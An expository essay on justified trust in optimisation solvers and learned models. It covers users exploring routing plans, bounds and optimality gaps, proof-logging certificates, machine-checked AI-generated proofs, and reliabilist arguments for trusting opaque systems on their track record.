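Three failures raise the probability to 78% only if they are independent. The calculation counts up to five minutes of work on one plan as an attempt, so three failures mean three different plans from the same solver. Three quick edits to a single plan are much weaker evidence, particularly if they all try to fix the same awkward corner of the map. If the second and third edits were bound to fail whenever the first did, the probability would stay at 50%.

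The user also needs to know what a sensible change looks like. Suppose a newcomer to routing can improve only 10% of medium plans and 20% of poor ones. Her three failures give

1 / (1 + 0.9³ + 0.8³) ≈ 0.45

which is not much better than the one third she started with. She would be wrong to conclude that the solver must be good because she couldn't beat it. Liu and colleagues gave their participants a video, a practice problem and examples of good and bad plans. Their maps also had at most 15 customers, so a route that crossed itself was easy to see. Few people could find improvements by eye in a plan for 3,407 customers.

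Even an expert searches only a tiny part of the possibilities. A problem with 15 customers and four electricians has about 10^15 possible plans, but moving a single customer gives at most 255 edits, because each of the 15 can go in 17 other places. An expert can also get stuck at a local optimum such as the pack AB. To reach BC, she has to remove A, which lowers the value from 17 to 7, before she adds C, and it would be natural to put A back at that point.

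This matters more for real solvers than for the simulated ones. The researchers made the medium and poor plans by rerunning the solver with a limit on how good its answer could be, and those plans may have contained easy improvements. Many practical heuristics finish by trying the same moves a user would try, such as moving one customer or swapping two. If such a heuristic returns a plan that is 15% too long, a user who tries only those moves will never shorten it. She would also fail to shorten a good solver's plan, so she couldn't tell from her failures which kind of solver she had.

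The faults in the experiment were also large, whereas in tests by Queiroga and colleagues, the strongest heuristic's best plan for 3,407 customers was less than 0.1% longer than the best known plan. Users exploring alternatives by hand can readily expose a bad solver, but they are unlikely to be able to tell a good one from an excellent one.

With only ten people in each group, the effect sizes are uncertain. The two significant differences between the group with the button and the group that could only look had p-values of 0.040 and 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Participants also lost nothing if they trusted the wrong solver. People with more at stake might explore more carefully or refuse to rely on any solver.

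Exploring also takes time. Participants without relevant expertise spent significantly longer on the plans when they could edit them. A dispatcher can't spend five minutes on every route while the vans wait. But if the solver performs about equally well from day to day, what she learns by exploring plans on a few quiet mornings also applies to later ones. She would need to start again if the firm doubled its number of customers or changed the software.

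### Control without a test

Users might trust a solver more after editing its plans simply because they like being in control. Dietvorst and colleagues found strong evidence for such an effect in three studies where participants chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The size of the change they could make mattered little. Those who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more inclined to believe that the algorithm was better than they were.

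If people had wanted to correct the algorithm's mistakes, they should have valued being allowed to make larger adjustments. They seem to have wanted some say in the result, and a little was enough. It made them more willing to use the algorithm, which helped them because the algorithm performed better than they did. A firm could allow the same small adjustments to a bad algorithm's output, and people would probably become more willing to use that algorithm too.

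In the second routing experiment, the group with the button trusted the medium solver less than the people who could only look at its plans. The wish for control can't fully explain this result, because by itself it should have raised trust in every solver that people could edit. Participants must have learned something from their attempts.

The distinction also helps explain a less encouraging result for planners based on language models. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. A conventional planner was always right, while a language model was right half the time. In one version, participants could ask the language model to revise its plan from one of two steps. Their average trust after the revision was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the basic version, which they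 couldn't revise. They also judged fewer plans correctly (1.38 out of 2, compared with 1.52). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trust ratings are hard to compare because people rated the basic version after learning whether the plan was right.

Still, there is good reason to expect this sort of revision to help less than editing a route, because the participant only chose where the revision would start and the model made the change. Nothing on the screen showed whether the new plan was better. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the planner would correct itself and then checked the revised plan less carefully. Whether the plans were correct had a much larger effect on trust. The conventional planner's rating reached 6.27 after people learned that its plans were correct.

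Questioning a system in a dialogue can have the same weakness. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compares a chat interface for asking about a model's predictions with a dashboard of explanations. The chat improved people's understanding of the model and raised their trust, but users of both interfaces clearly over-relied on it, and more so when a language model powered the chat. The researchers suspect that the explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the system. A dialogue can include a test, for example if the user asks what the prediction would be without the roadworks and the software reruns the model. But a fluent explanation of why the model made a prediction doesn't give her anything to test herself.

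### Plans with more than one aim

Routing plans with a single objective are the easiest to compare, because the shorter of two feasible plans is better. The problem-solving loop came from a study of brachytherapy, where plans are much harder to compare. In this treatment for prostate cancer, surgeons use needles to place small radioactive seeds in the prostate. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to control the tumour while sparing the urethra and rectum, and there is no agreed rule for how much of one aim to give up for the other.

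Liu and colleagues built a tool that let clinicians add, remove and move seeds, compare two plans slice by slice, or keep some seeds in place and have the solver rearrange the rest. They held two rounds of interviews, each with seven radiation oncology professionals. They also included results from a pilot session with an experienced oncologist on the research team.

The first round concerned the standard treatment, which covers the whole prostate. The oncologist in the pilot strongly criticised the solver's plan because the needles weren't symmetrical. The other participants agreed that symmetry was important. One reason they gave was that surgeons found a symmetrical plan easier to remember, which made the operation faster and reduced mistakes. The solver had not taken symmetry into account, so the researchers changed the solver. People's reactions to the plan had exposed a fault in the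 model of the problem that further optimisation would not have fixed.

In the second round, participants worked on focal therapy, a newer approach that concentrates the radiation on the tumours. They ranked four plans: one they made by hand, an automatic plan with an estimated 0.87 probability of controlling the tumour, the same plan after they had tried to improve it, and another automatic plan with a probability of 0.96. The handmade plan, the revised plan and the second automatic plan received roughly equal ranks. Yet all eight people, including the oncologist from the pilot, ranked fully automatic planning last for trust. "I don't trust any black-box," one said. At the end, half trusted manual planning most and half interactive planning.

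Using the tool seems to have improved opinions of the treatment more than opinions of the solver. Five of the eight had preferred whole-gland therapy at the start, and three of them changed their minds. One of the three credited the tool's map of tumour cells, which is new information about the patient and has little to do with exploration. Nobody used the option to fix some seeds and re-optimise, although most said it would be useful. Because no one knew which plan was best for the patient, the study can't show whether any of these changes in trust were justified.

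Repairing a work schedule falls between the two cases. Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, tested a tool with 28 employees of Terranova, a software company for the utilities sector. Participants received schedules that were inefficient or broke a rule and had to improve them, half by hand and half with the tool. The tool checks whether moving one job or swapping two would reduce the busiest worker's load, and lists the changes that would. It therefore does the search that the routing participants had to do themselves.

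With the tool, people answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% by hand, and the median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71. Leigh and colleagues did not measure trust, but the results on two questions suggest how it could go wrong. On one, the tool recommended a schedule that wasn't the best, and every respondent gave an answer that was optimal by the tool's standards. On the other, a job needed two instruments that belonged to different workers, and the solution was to move one of the instruments. The tool looped because moving the job couldn't solve the problem, and only 29% of respondents gave a correct schedule.

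A tool that searches for improvements makes the user's exploration faster and more thorough, but she tends to stop exploring when the tool runs out of suggestions. Its failure to find further improvements is evidence only about the kinds of change it tests. A coordinator who knew that the tool tested moves and swaps of jobs would think of the instruments sooner than one who saw only that the suggestions had run out.

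### Steering a learned model

People usually can't test a learned model's prediction by editing it. If a courier's model predicts that a delivery round will take 69 minutes, the dispatcher can change the number to 60, but she has no objective value on the screen to show which figure is more accurate. She can instead change the inputs and see how the prediction changes. If she has access to the model's internals, she can also change the calculation itself.

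Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, studied a technique for this called activation steering, which makes an internal feature stronger or weaker while the model runs. Their tool breaks up the activity of an image classifier into features, such as one that responds to text and another that responds to women, and estimates how much each contributed to the prediction. A slider then sets a value m between −1 and 1, and the tool replaces the feature's activation a with

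a × (1 + m)

so that −1 switches the feature off and 1 doubles it.

Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers used the tool to investigate two errors. In one, words written across a picture led the model to misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. Participants first saw only the features and their estimated contributions, and later received the sliders.

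In the first stage, two of the eight participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because they were plausible and coherent. Once participants had the sliders, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded. When one participant turned down the text features and turned up the banana features, "zebra" fell from 72% to 11% and "banana" rose to 80%. All eight corrected both errors, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second.

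A test is a better basis for trusting an explanation than plausibility. Attribution only estimates which features mattered, while switching a feature off shows whether the prediction depends on it. Labarta and colleagues caution that the sliders always came second, so practice may explain some of the change. Both errors were also easy to spot in the pictures themselves.

Participants could correct an error with very little understanding. One fixed the first error on the fourth try without identifying the problem or the feature responsible. Only one of the eight participants understood that the slider multiplied the feature's activation. Three pointed out that fixing a single prediction doesn't mean the fix will work on other images, and three worried that changing one feature might disturb others. One proposed a score that would show how much each local repair worsened the model's performance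 elsewhere.

The tool also showed participants the correct label next to each picture, which ordinary users wouldn't have, so they could tell at once whether a change had improved the prediction. Suppose a customer could adjust the features of a model that predicts whether her parcel will be late. She turns down the feature for rain, and the prediction changes from "late" to "on time". If she can see from her window that the roads are dry, she has good reason to doubt the first prediction. Otherwise, she knows that the prediction depended on rain, but not which prediction to believe.

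## Checking an output without knowing how it was found

A user who has tried and failed to improve a plan has some evidence that it is good, but a better plan may still exist. A calculation can sometimes determine with certainty whether one does, and it works equally well if the plan came from a solver, a colleague or a guess.

### Feasible, good enough, best

In the packing problem, the bag holds 10 kg, and the items are A (5 kg, worth 10), B (4 kg, worth 7), C (6 kg, worth 12) and D (3 kg, worth 5). Someone hands over the pack BC without saying where it came from.

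To check that BC is feasible, the recipient adds 4 kg to 6 kg and gets 10 kg, exactly the limit. Adding 7 to 12 confirms that it is worth 19.

She doesn't know what the best pack is worth, but she can check whether BC, worth 19, is good enough by comparing it with an upper limit. A and C are worth 2 per kilogram, and B and D are worth less, so no 10 kg pack can be worth more than 20. BC therefore achieves at least 19/20, or 95%, of the best possible value.

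To check that BC is the best, she has to rule out a pack worth 20, the only whole number above 19 that the limit allows. Such a pack would have to weigh exactly 10 kg and contain only A and C, because any B or D would pull the average below 2 per kilogram. But A weighs 5 kg, C weighs 6 kg, and together they weigh 11 kg, so no pack is worth 20 and BC is the best.

She has verified the answer without seeing any search and without listing the 16 packings. Her argument is a certificate, meaning extra information that lets anyone check a claim about an output without knowing how a program or person found it.

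A pack can pass some of these checks and fail others. AB fits and is worth 17, which is at least 85% of the best possible value, so a user who needs only 80% can accept it. But AB isn't optimal, because BC also fits and is worth more. Finding one better pack is enough to show that a pack isn't optimal, while showing that it is optimal takes an argument that covers every pack.

### Bounds and the optimality gap

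The figure of 20 is an upper bound on the value of any pack. Every feasible pack also gives a lower bound, because the best pack must be worth at least as much. In routing, where shorter is better, the roles are reversed. Any feasible plan gives an upper bound on the shortest distance, and the hard part is to find a lower bound. The optimality gap measures how far apart the two are:

gap = difference between the solution's value and the bound ÷ the bound

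(Some solvers divide by the solution's value instead.) For BC and the bound of 20, the gap is 1/20, or 5%. Once the recipient has ruled out 20, the bound falls to 19 and the gap to zero, although the pack has not changed. The gap is therefore the most by which the solution could fall short of the best possible value. A large gap may mean that the solution is poor, or only that the bound is loose.

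Solvers usually obtain bounds by relaxing the problem, which means loosening its rules, as in the Korean bar tour, where the walker could be split in half and sent down different roads. If the packer may cut up items, her best pack is all of A and five sixths of C, which weighs 10 kg and is worth 20. The looser rule also allows every pack of whole items, so none of those can be worth more than 20.

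A bound like this can be used to check a result from any other program. The heuristic AILS-II found a plan of length 678,643 for 3,407 customers. Suppose an exact solver, working on the same data, had shown that no plan could be shorter than 670,000 (an invented figure). The gap would be 8,643/670,000, so a dispatcher could be sure that the plan was at most about 1.3% longer than the shortest possible one, even if the exact solver had never found a decent plan itself. But both programs must work on the same problem. If the exact solver's version of the packing problem made D compulsory, it would report that no pack is worth more than 17, and BC would appear to beat the best possible value.

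Most metaheuristics supply no bound themselves because they provide information only about the candidates they try, and an optimal solution must also be at least as good as every untried one. Some of the experts consulted by Stegherr and colleagues wanted to know the share of the search space explored. This would help users decide whether to run the algorithm longer, but it is a much weaker assurance than a bound. A search that has tried 15 of the 16 packings (94%) may still have missed BC, while the bound of 20 holds for all 16 and can be calculated without trying any.

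Sometimes nobody has a useful bound. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) describes efforts to build the smallest circuit for one step of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Since 2001, researchers have published nine circuits for it, and the record has fallen from 108 gates to 88, most recently with help from OpenAI's models. Anyone can check that the 88-gate circuit works. But the only known lower bound, from a simple count, is 32 gates, which leaves a gap of 56 gates, or 175% of the bound. Much smaller circuits may exist, or 88 may be the minimum.

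### Solvers that write proofs

Users can inspect a good pack that a solver finds, but they have no such object to inspect when the solver reports that nothing better exists. Pandey calls this asymmetry the refutation gap. Unless the solver supplies a certificate, users have to trust tens of thousands of lines of heavily optimised code.

A bug in that code could produce a wrong result and leave nothing to inspect. Many solvers also calculate with rounded numbers and tolerate tiny violations of a constraint, so an answer close to a limit can differ from what exact arithmetic would give.

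Proof logging lets users catch such errors. As *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) explains, a solver with proof logging produces an answer and a proof that it is correct, and a separate program, the proof checker, verifies the proof. The technique began with SAT solvers, which decide whether a list of yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a set of conditions.

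Here is roughly what a log could contain for the packing problem. Let a be 1 if item A is in the bag and 0 if it is not, and likewise for b, c and d. The solver has found BC, so it assumes that a better pack exists and derives a contradiction:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5a + 4b + 6c + 3d ≤ 10 | Weight limit |
| 2 | 10a + 7b + 12c + 5d ≥ 20 | Assumption: the pack beats 19 |
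| 3 | b + d ≤ 0, so b = d = 0 | Twice line 1, minus line 2 |
| 4 | 10a + 12c ≥ 20 | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | a = 1 | c is at most 1, so 10a ≥ 8; round up |
| 6 | c = 1 | a is at most 1, so 12c ≥ 10; round up |
| 7 | 11 ≤ 10, which is false | Lines 1, 5 and 6 |

The checker can be far simpler than the solver because it only has to multiply, add and round, without choosing what to try next. Someone reading the log can't tell why the solver doubled line 1, but can check that step without knowing the reason.

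VeriPB, a format for logs of this kind, uses the same sort of reasoning with inequalities. *PBLean* (2026) describes two ways to make the checker trustworthy. One is to use CakePB, a checker that has been mathematically proved correct. The other is to import VeriPB logs into Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *PBLean* proves once that its checking program is sound, then runs it as compiled code to save time. Pandey points out that this shortcut in Lean requires users to trust the compiler as well as Lean's small core.

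Checking can take longer than solving, and in Pandey's tests on small circuits it took about 1.9 times as long. The typical proof was 1.1 megabytes, and the largest was 301 megabytes and took more than seven minutes to check. A dispatcher can't hold the vans that long, but a firm could check the morning's plans in the afternoon to learn how far to trust the solver the next day.

Pandey re-examined 121 earlier results about minimal circuits that had rested on a solver's report alone. A checker verified proofs for 111, a counting argument settled the other ten, and none turned out to be wrong. The checks were still useful, because before them nobody could have told these results from a set in which a bug had corrupted a few.

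A certificate may also cover only part of the solver's work. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an option in the solver SCIP to write certificates in another format, VIPR. Like most solvers, SCIP first simplifies the problem, a step called presolving. The certificate proves that the solution is best for the simplified problem, and a second certificate shows that the solution satisfies the constraints of the original. If a bug in presolving removed the best solution, both certificates could still be valid.

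*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026), which proves one case of a conjecture about families of sets, ran into a similar limit. The researchers' program split the problem into 38 parts. The certificates for these parts, written in SCIP's format, took up 14 gigabytes, and a checker validated them in 33 minutes of computing time. They did not cover the split itself, so the researchers had to confirm separately that the 38 parts made up the whole problem.

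### Proofs that arrive before anyone understands them

Mathematicians once argued over whether they could accept the four-colour theorem without reading every step of its proof. Now they may receive a proof that software has checked but no one has yet understood.

One recent example concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition mentions three variables. Trying every setting of n yes-or-no variables takes 2^n attempts. Better methods exist, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. The proof gives an algorithm whose exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows.

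The proof came with a version in Lean, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The computer's check of that version established that the hypothesis was false before people had worked out why. Two days later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted simpler proofs, and Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's to understand the result. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced an 18-page "elementary and self-contained" proof, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They had used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem, but the main ideas were their own.

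With Fermat's Last Theorem, the order was reversed, as mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s, well before Anthropic's Claude formalized it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude took 11 days to turn the 129 pages into 13 million lines of Lean. The code includes about 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to SiliconANGLE. The original proof or a textbook is still a better way to understand the theorem than the code.

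Even a person who checks a proof by hand may not understand it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a handwritten proof as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

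Machine checking matters more as the volume of work grows. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in a single night. Some of the most important manuscripts, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, came with Lean versions. Specialists can rely on those theorems at once and choose which proofs to study first.

Understanding a result still helps people see what it is good for. The algorithm behind the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) will not speed up scheduling software, though someone who knew only that the hypothesis was false might expect it to. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no input that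 fits in a computer will ever benefit from the algorithm. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the basic form of routing. Szeider also read the statement that Lean had checked and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker bound. Somebody has to do this for every formal proof, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the one people care about.

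### A check covers only what somebody stated

Software proofs show how narrow a checked property can be. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

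EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs always exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. They are valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. But a compression library that always returned an empty file could also pass, since it would never crash.

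Faults can also lie outside the part of a program that a proof covers. Ten AI agents built the compression program *lean-zip* and proved it correct, according to kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*, whose author then tried to break the program. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they did find two bugs outside the part the proofs covered, according to the results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

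Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but both examples support it.

In optimisation, the main risk is that the model misstates the user's problem. If the model omits the rule that the first-aid kit, D, must go in the bag, the seven-line proof that BC is the best pack is still valid, but BC is the wrong pack. The same limit applies when an AI agent rewrites an optimisation model so that it solves faster. *RPX* (2026) certifies how the rewritten model relates to the original, but a person or another tool still has to confirm that the original matches the user's plain-language request. Showing clients a plan and letting them edit it is still the better way to find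 a missing rule, because a checker can use only the rules it is given.

### Forecasts

A courier's learned model predicts that an afternoon round will take 69 minutes. The dispatcher can check the arithmetic, but she can't check the prediction until the van comes back, and by then she has already promised the customers a time. Past rounds can show how far off the model usually is, which is evidence about today's forecast but can't confirm that it is right.

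Certified plans can also depend on forecasts in their input data. A proof that a route is the fastest assumes the travel times are correct, and those often come from a learned model. In the packing problem, the value of C might likewise be an estimate, and if C turns out to be worth only 8, the best pack is AB.

Users who can't check a forecast can sometimes check how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. If C is worth v, then BC is worth v + 7, which is always 2 more than CD. AB is worth 17 whatever v is, and no other pack that fits can beat these three. So BC remains a best pack as long as v is at least 10, the same threshold as in the simple packing rule. The packer can therefore choose BC without confirming the forecast that C is worth 12, provided C is worth at least 10.

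A slower, more accurate calculation can check some predictions in advance. In one problem that Stegherr and colleagues describe, engineers look for the shape of hole that puts the least stress on a metal plate, using a surrogate model to predict the stress for each shape. Because the model's predictions contain errors, the experts wanted to recheck the most promising shapes with a conventional simulation. This would expose a shape that the model had rated too highly, but a good shape that it had rated too low would never be simulated.

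### Where an answer came from

A certificate can be checked without knowing how the answer was found, so it can't settle a dispute about where the answer came from. The argument over the Navier–Stokes equations is an example. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can check the Lean version by machine, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. Who deserves credit for the proof is still an open question.

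Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked privately on related equations for about a year. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and built on methods by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says its agents started on 1 September, after the company heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and reached their result on 5 September. Buckmaster contacted an OpenAI mathematician on 3 September, after hearing that the company had learned of the pair's progress.

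*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any tie to the pair's research. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the company said its researchers and agents had not looked at the pair's private data. In its first account, it also said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Popular AI adds that no evidence proves the pair's private work trained the model behind the proof.

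The mathematician Olga Holtz wrote that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *No. 025*). To settle it, an investigator would need records of what went into the model's training and what its agents read, which only OpenAI holds. The published paper lists "OPENAI" as its only author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) objects that readers therefore can't tell which ideas came from earlier mathematicians, the company's staff or its agents.

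Provenance can matter for ordinary plans too. Suppose a delivery firm's planner predicts which drivers will work fastest using medical records the firm had no right to see. The schedule might obey every working-time rule and come with a valid proof that it is the best one for the predicted speeds. A driver who suspected the misuse would have to see where the predictions came from to confirm it, because the proof would be the same if they had come from data the firm was allowed to use.

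## Whether trust without retracing can be justified

A dispatcher can't check a forecast until the van comes back, and a doctor may have to act on a learned model's diagnosis before any test can confirm it. Neither can retrace how the model reached its answer. A simple argument concludes that they shouldn't trust it:

1. A person is justified in trusting an output only if she has access to the reasons for it.
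2. Users of opaque systems have no access to those reasons.
3. So their trust is unjustified.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) trace this worry to epistemic opacity, because they treat the steps of a computation as the steps of a justification. If justified belief required a person to check every step, scientists would not be justified in believing most of their simulation results. Durán and Formanek compare this to an old puzzle about how mathematicians can know facts about every whole number when nobody can inspect them all.

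The philosopher Julian Newman rejects the claim that users must lack access. He blames opacity on poor software engineering and thinks well-designed programs avoid it. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details deliberately, so that programmers can use a component without knowing how it works. They cite John Symons and Jack Horner, who point out that nobody could test every path through a large program. Even a program with 100 independent yes-or-no branches has 2^100 paths. If access to every step is impossible, the argument depends on whether trust requires it.

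### Testimony, instruments and aspirin

People take most of what they know on someone else's word. A patient who has never seen her blood test believes her blood group is O because the laboratory told her. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone. If trust were justified only with access to the reasons, even the physicists would not have been justified in believing their own result.

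Some human sources differ from a model in that somebody knows the reasons and could explain them. The patient could ask the laboratory for its reasons, but the experienced dispatcher can't explain hunches that are usually right. A more important difference is that human witnesses can lose their reputation or their job if they are careless. A model faces no such penalty, although the firm that sells it does.

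In a later paper, *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán compares algorithms with instruments such as the microscope. People can use an instrument well, and justifiably trust it, without knowing how it works. For example, a cook can trust a thermometer that reads 0 °C in melting ice and 100 °C in boiling water. But two readings are enough only because thermometers behave smoothly in between, which their makers know from physics. A learned model can be right about two patients and wrong about a third who seems to fall between them, so it needs far more testing than a thermometer.

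In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors are justified in using these treatments because there is evidence that they help.

London adds that a convincing theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Researchers also gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer than the control group. In both cases, doctors could have given a patient a clear and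 reasonable explanation for a treatment that didn't work.

Aspirin differs from a diagnostic model in two ways. The drug's molecule stays the same, but a developer may later retrain the model. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, while developers often test a model only on old records. London accepts the second point and wants trials that compare diagnostic systems with standard care before hospitals adopt them.

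Critics of London object that a model's accuracy doesn't settle how patients will fare, because doctors have to interpret its output and patients have to accept it. Suppose a doctor alone is right 80% of the time and an opaque model 92%, but the doctor distrusts the model and follows it only half the time, at random. She will be right in

0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 80% = 86%

of cases. A readable model that is right 90% of the time would serve her patients better if she always followed it. Whether doctors would is a question for experiments, and in the apartment-price experiments described earlier, people followed a readable model no more closely than an opaque one.

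These examples show that the argument from missing reasons starts from too strong a premise. A person needs some reason to think an output is likely to be right, but it doesn't have to be the reason that produced the output.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek build on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Their version, computational reliabilism, applies this to computer simulations, and they think that much of it extends to other uses of computers. They name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable. For a model that reads medical scans, these might be:

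| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Engineers confirm that the software calculates what it should, and doctors compare its diagnoses with biopsies |
| Robustness analysis | Researchers retrain the model with another seed and see whether its diagnoses change |
| History of successes and failures | The hospital records how each diagnosis turned out |
| Expert knowledge | Radiologists decide which scans the model may read, and notice results that make no sense |

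How much each of these sources matters depends on the system. A climate simulation is based on well-tested physics, so its builders have good reason to trust it before they see its track record. Developers don't write a theory of disease into a learned medical model, so trust in it has to depend more on its track record. Some medical models would also do poorly on robustness, since Lockfisch and colleagues found that equally accurate models can give different results for many patients.

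An older objection to reliabilism comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined a reliable clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but he has no evidence that he has this power or that it works. Most people feel that his belief is unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it. A dispatcher who picks an excellent planner because she likes its logo is in the same position. Her trust matches the planner's quality only by luck, because she would have trusted a bad planner with the same logo just as much.

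*Beyond transparency* treats "reliability indicators" as central. These are the methods, measurements, practices and expert knowledge that give people grounds to call an algorithm reliable. A dispatcher who chose her planner on such grounds would have an answer to BonJour. Durán also prefers to define reliability as a propensity, meaning what a system would do over an appropriate range of cases, and not just as the frequency of past successes. A route planner that has run only on quiet Sundays may have a perfect record but perform poorly in weekday traffic, so someone has to test it in simulated weekday conditions to learn about its propensity.

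*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the theory to teams of people and AI systems. Complementarity means that the team does better than either the person or the system alone, and the paper treats evidence of it as another reliability indicator. For a doctor who makes every final diagnosis, the team's record is more relevant than the model's.

### What a clean record proves

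Suppose a model has made 300 diagnoses and later tests confirmed every one. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^300. For an error rate of 1%, that is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

A model that erred more than 1% of the time would therefore have less than a 5% chance of producing this record. Statisticians express this by saying that, at 95% confidence, the error rate is at most about 1%. For n cases without an error, the limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, the answer is

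p ≈ 3/n

which is why statisticians call it the rule of three. A single error among the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A clean record of 300 cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the hospital makes 20,000 diagnoses a year, an error rate of 1% means 200 wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble those 300, and most objections to relying on track records are objections to that assumption.

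**Which cases does the record cover?** Suppose 270 of the 300 scans came from a new scanner and 30 from an old one, which also took today's patient's scan. The limit is then about 1.1% for the new scanner but 10% for the old one. The patient is also 74 and has a pacemaker, and the record may include no one like her. A narrower class of cases is more relevant to her but contains less evidence. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the class the generality problem.

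A reliabilist can reply that experts know which differences matter. The scanner probably affects the model's errors, while the day of the week probably doesn't. This reply is reasonable, but it makes trust depend on experts understanding what affects the model's errors. With a learned model, even experts may not know this until they have tested the model on many kinds of case.

A system's track record may not apply after conditions change, for example when a scanner's software is updated. London proposes approving each system only for specific uses, looking for the conditions in which it breaks down, and continuing to audit it once it is in service. Auditing works better the sooner errors come to light. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the first error will occur after about 20 cases on average. A courier will notice within days that the forecasts have got worse, because the vans come back each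 evening. A missed tumour may stay hidden for a year, while the model processes thousands more scans.

Rare but very harmful errors are hard to rule out from past cases. Suppose following the model saves an hour, but one kind of error does as much harm as losing 10,000 hours. By the threshold given earlier, L/(1 + L), following the model is worthwhile only if it makes that error less than about once in 10,000 cases. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 30,000 cases without such an error, and few hospitals have that many.

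Here, knowing how something works has an advantage over a track record. An engineer can be confident in a new bridge without having watched 30,000 copies stand, because she knows how its materials behave under load. London agrees that structural engineering meets this standard but thinks medicine usually can't, because doctors know too little about the causes of disease. A doctor's own record is also far too short to rule out a one-in-10,000 error, so refusing to use the model doesn't remove the risk. It makes more sense to compare the doctor with the model and save second opinions for the patients whom a mistake would hurt most.

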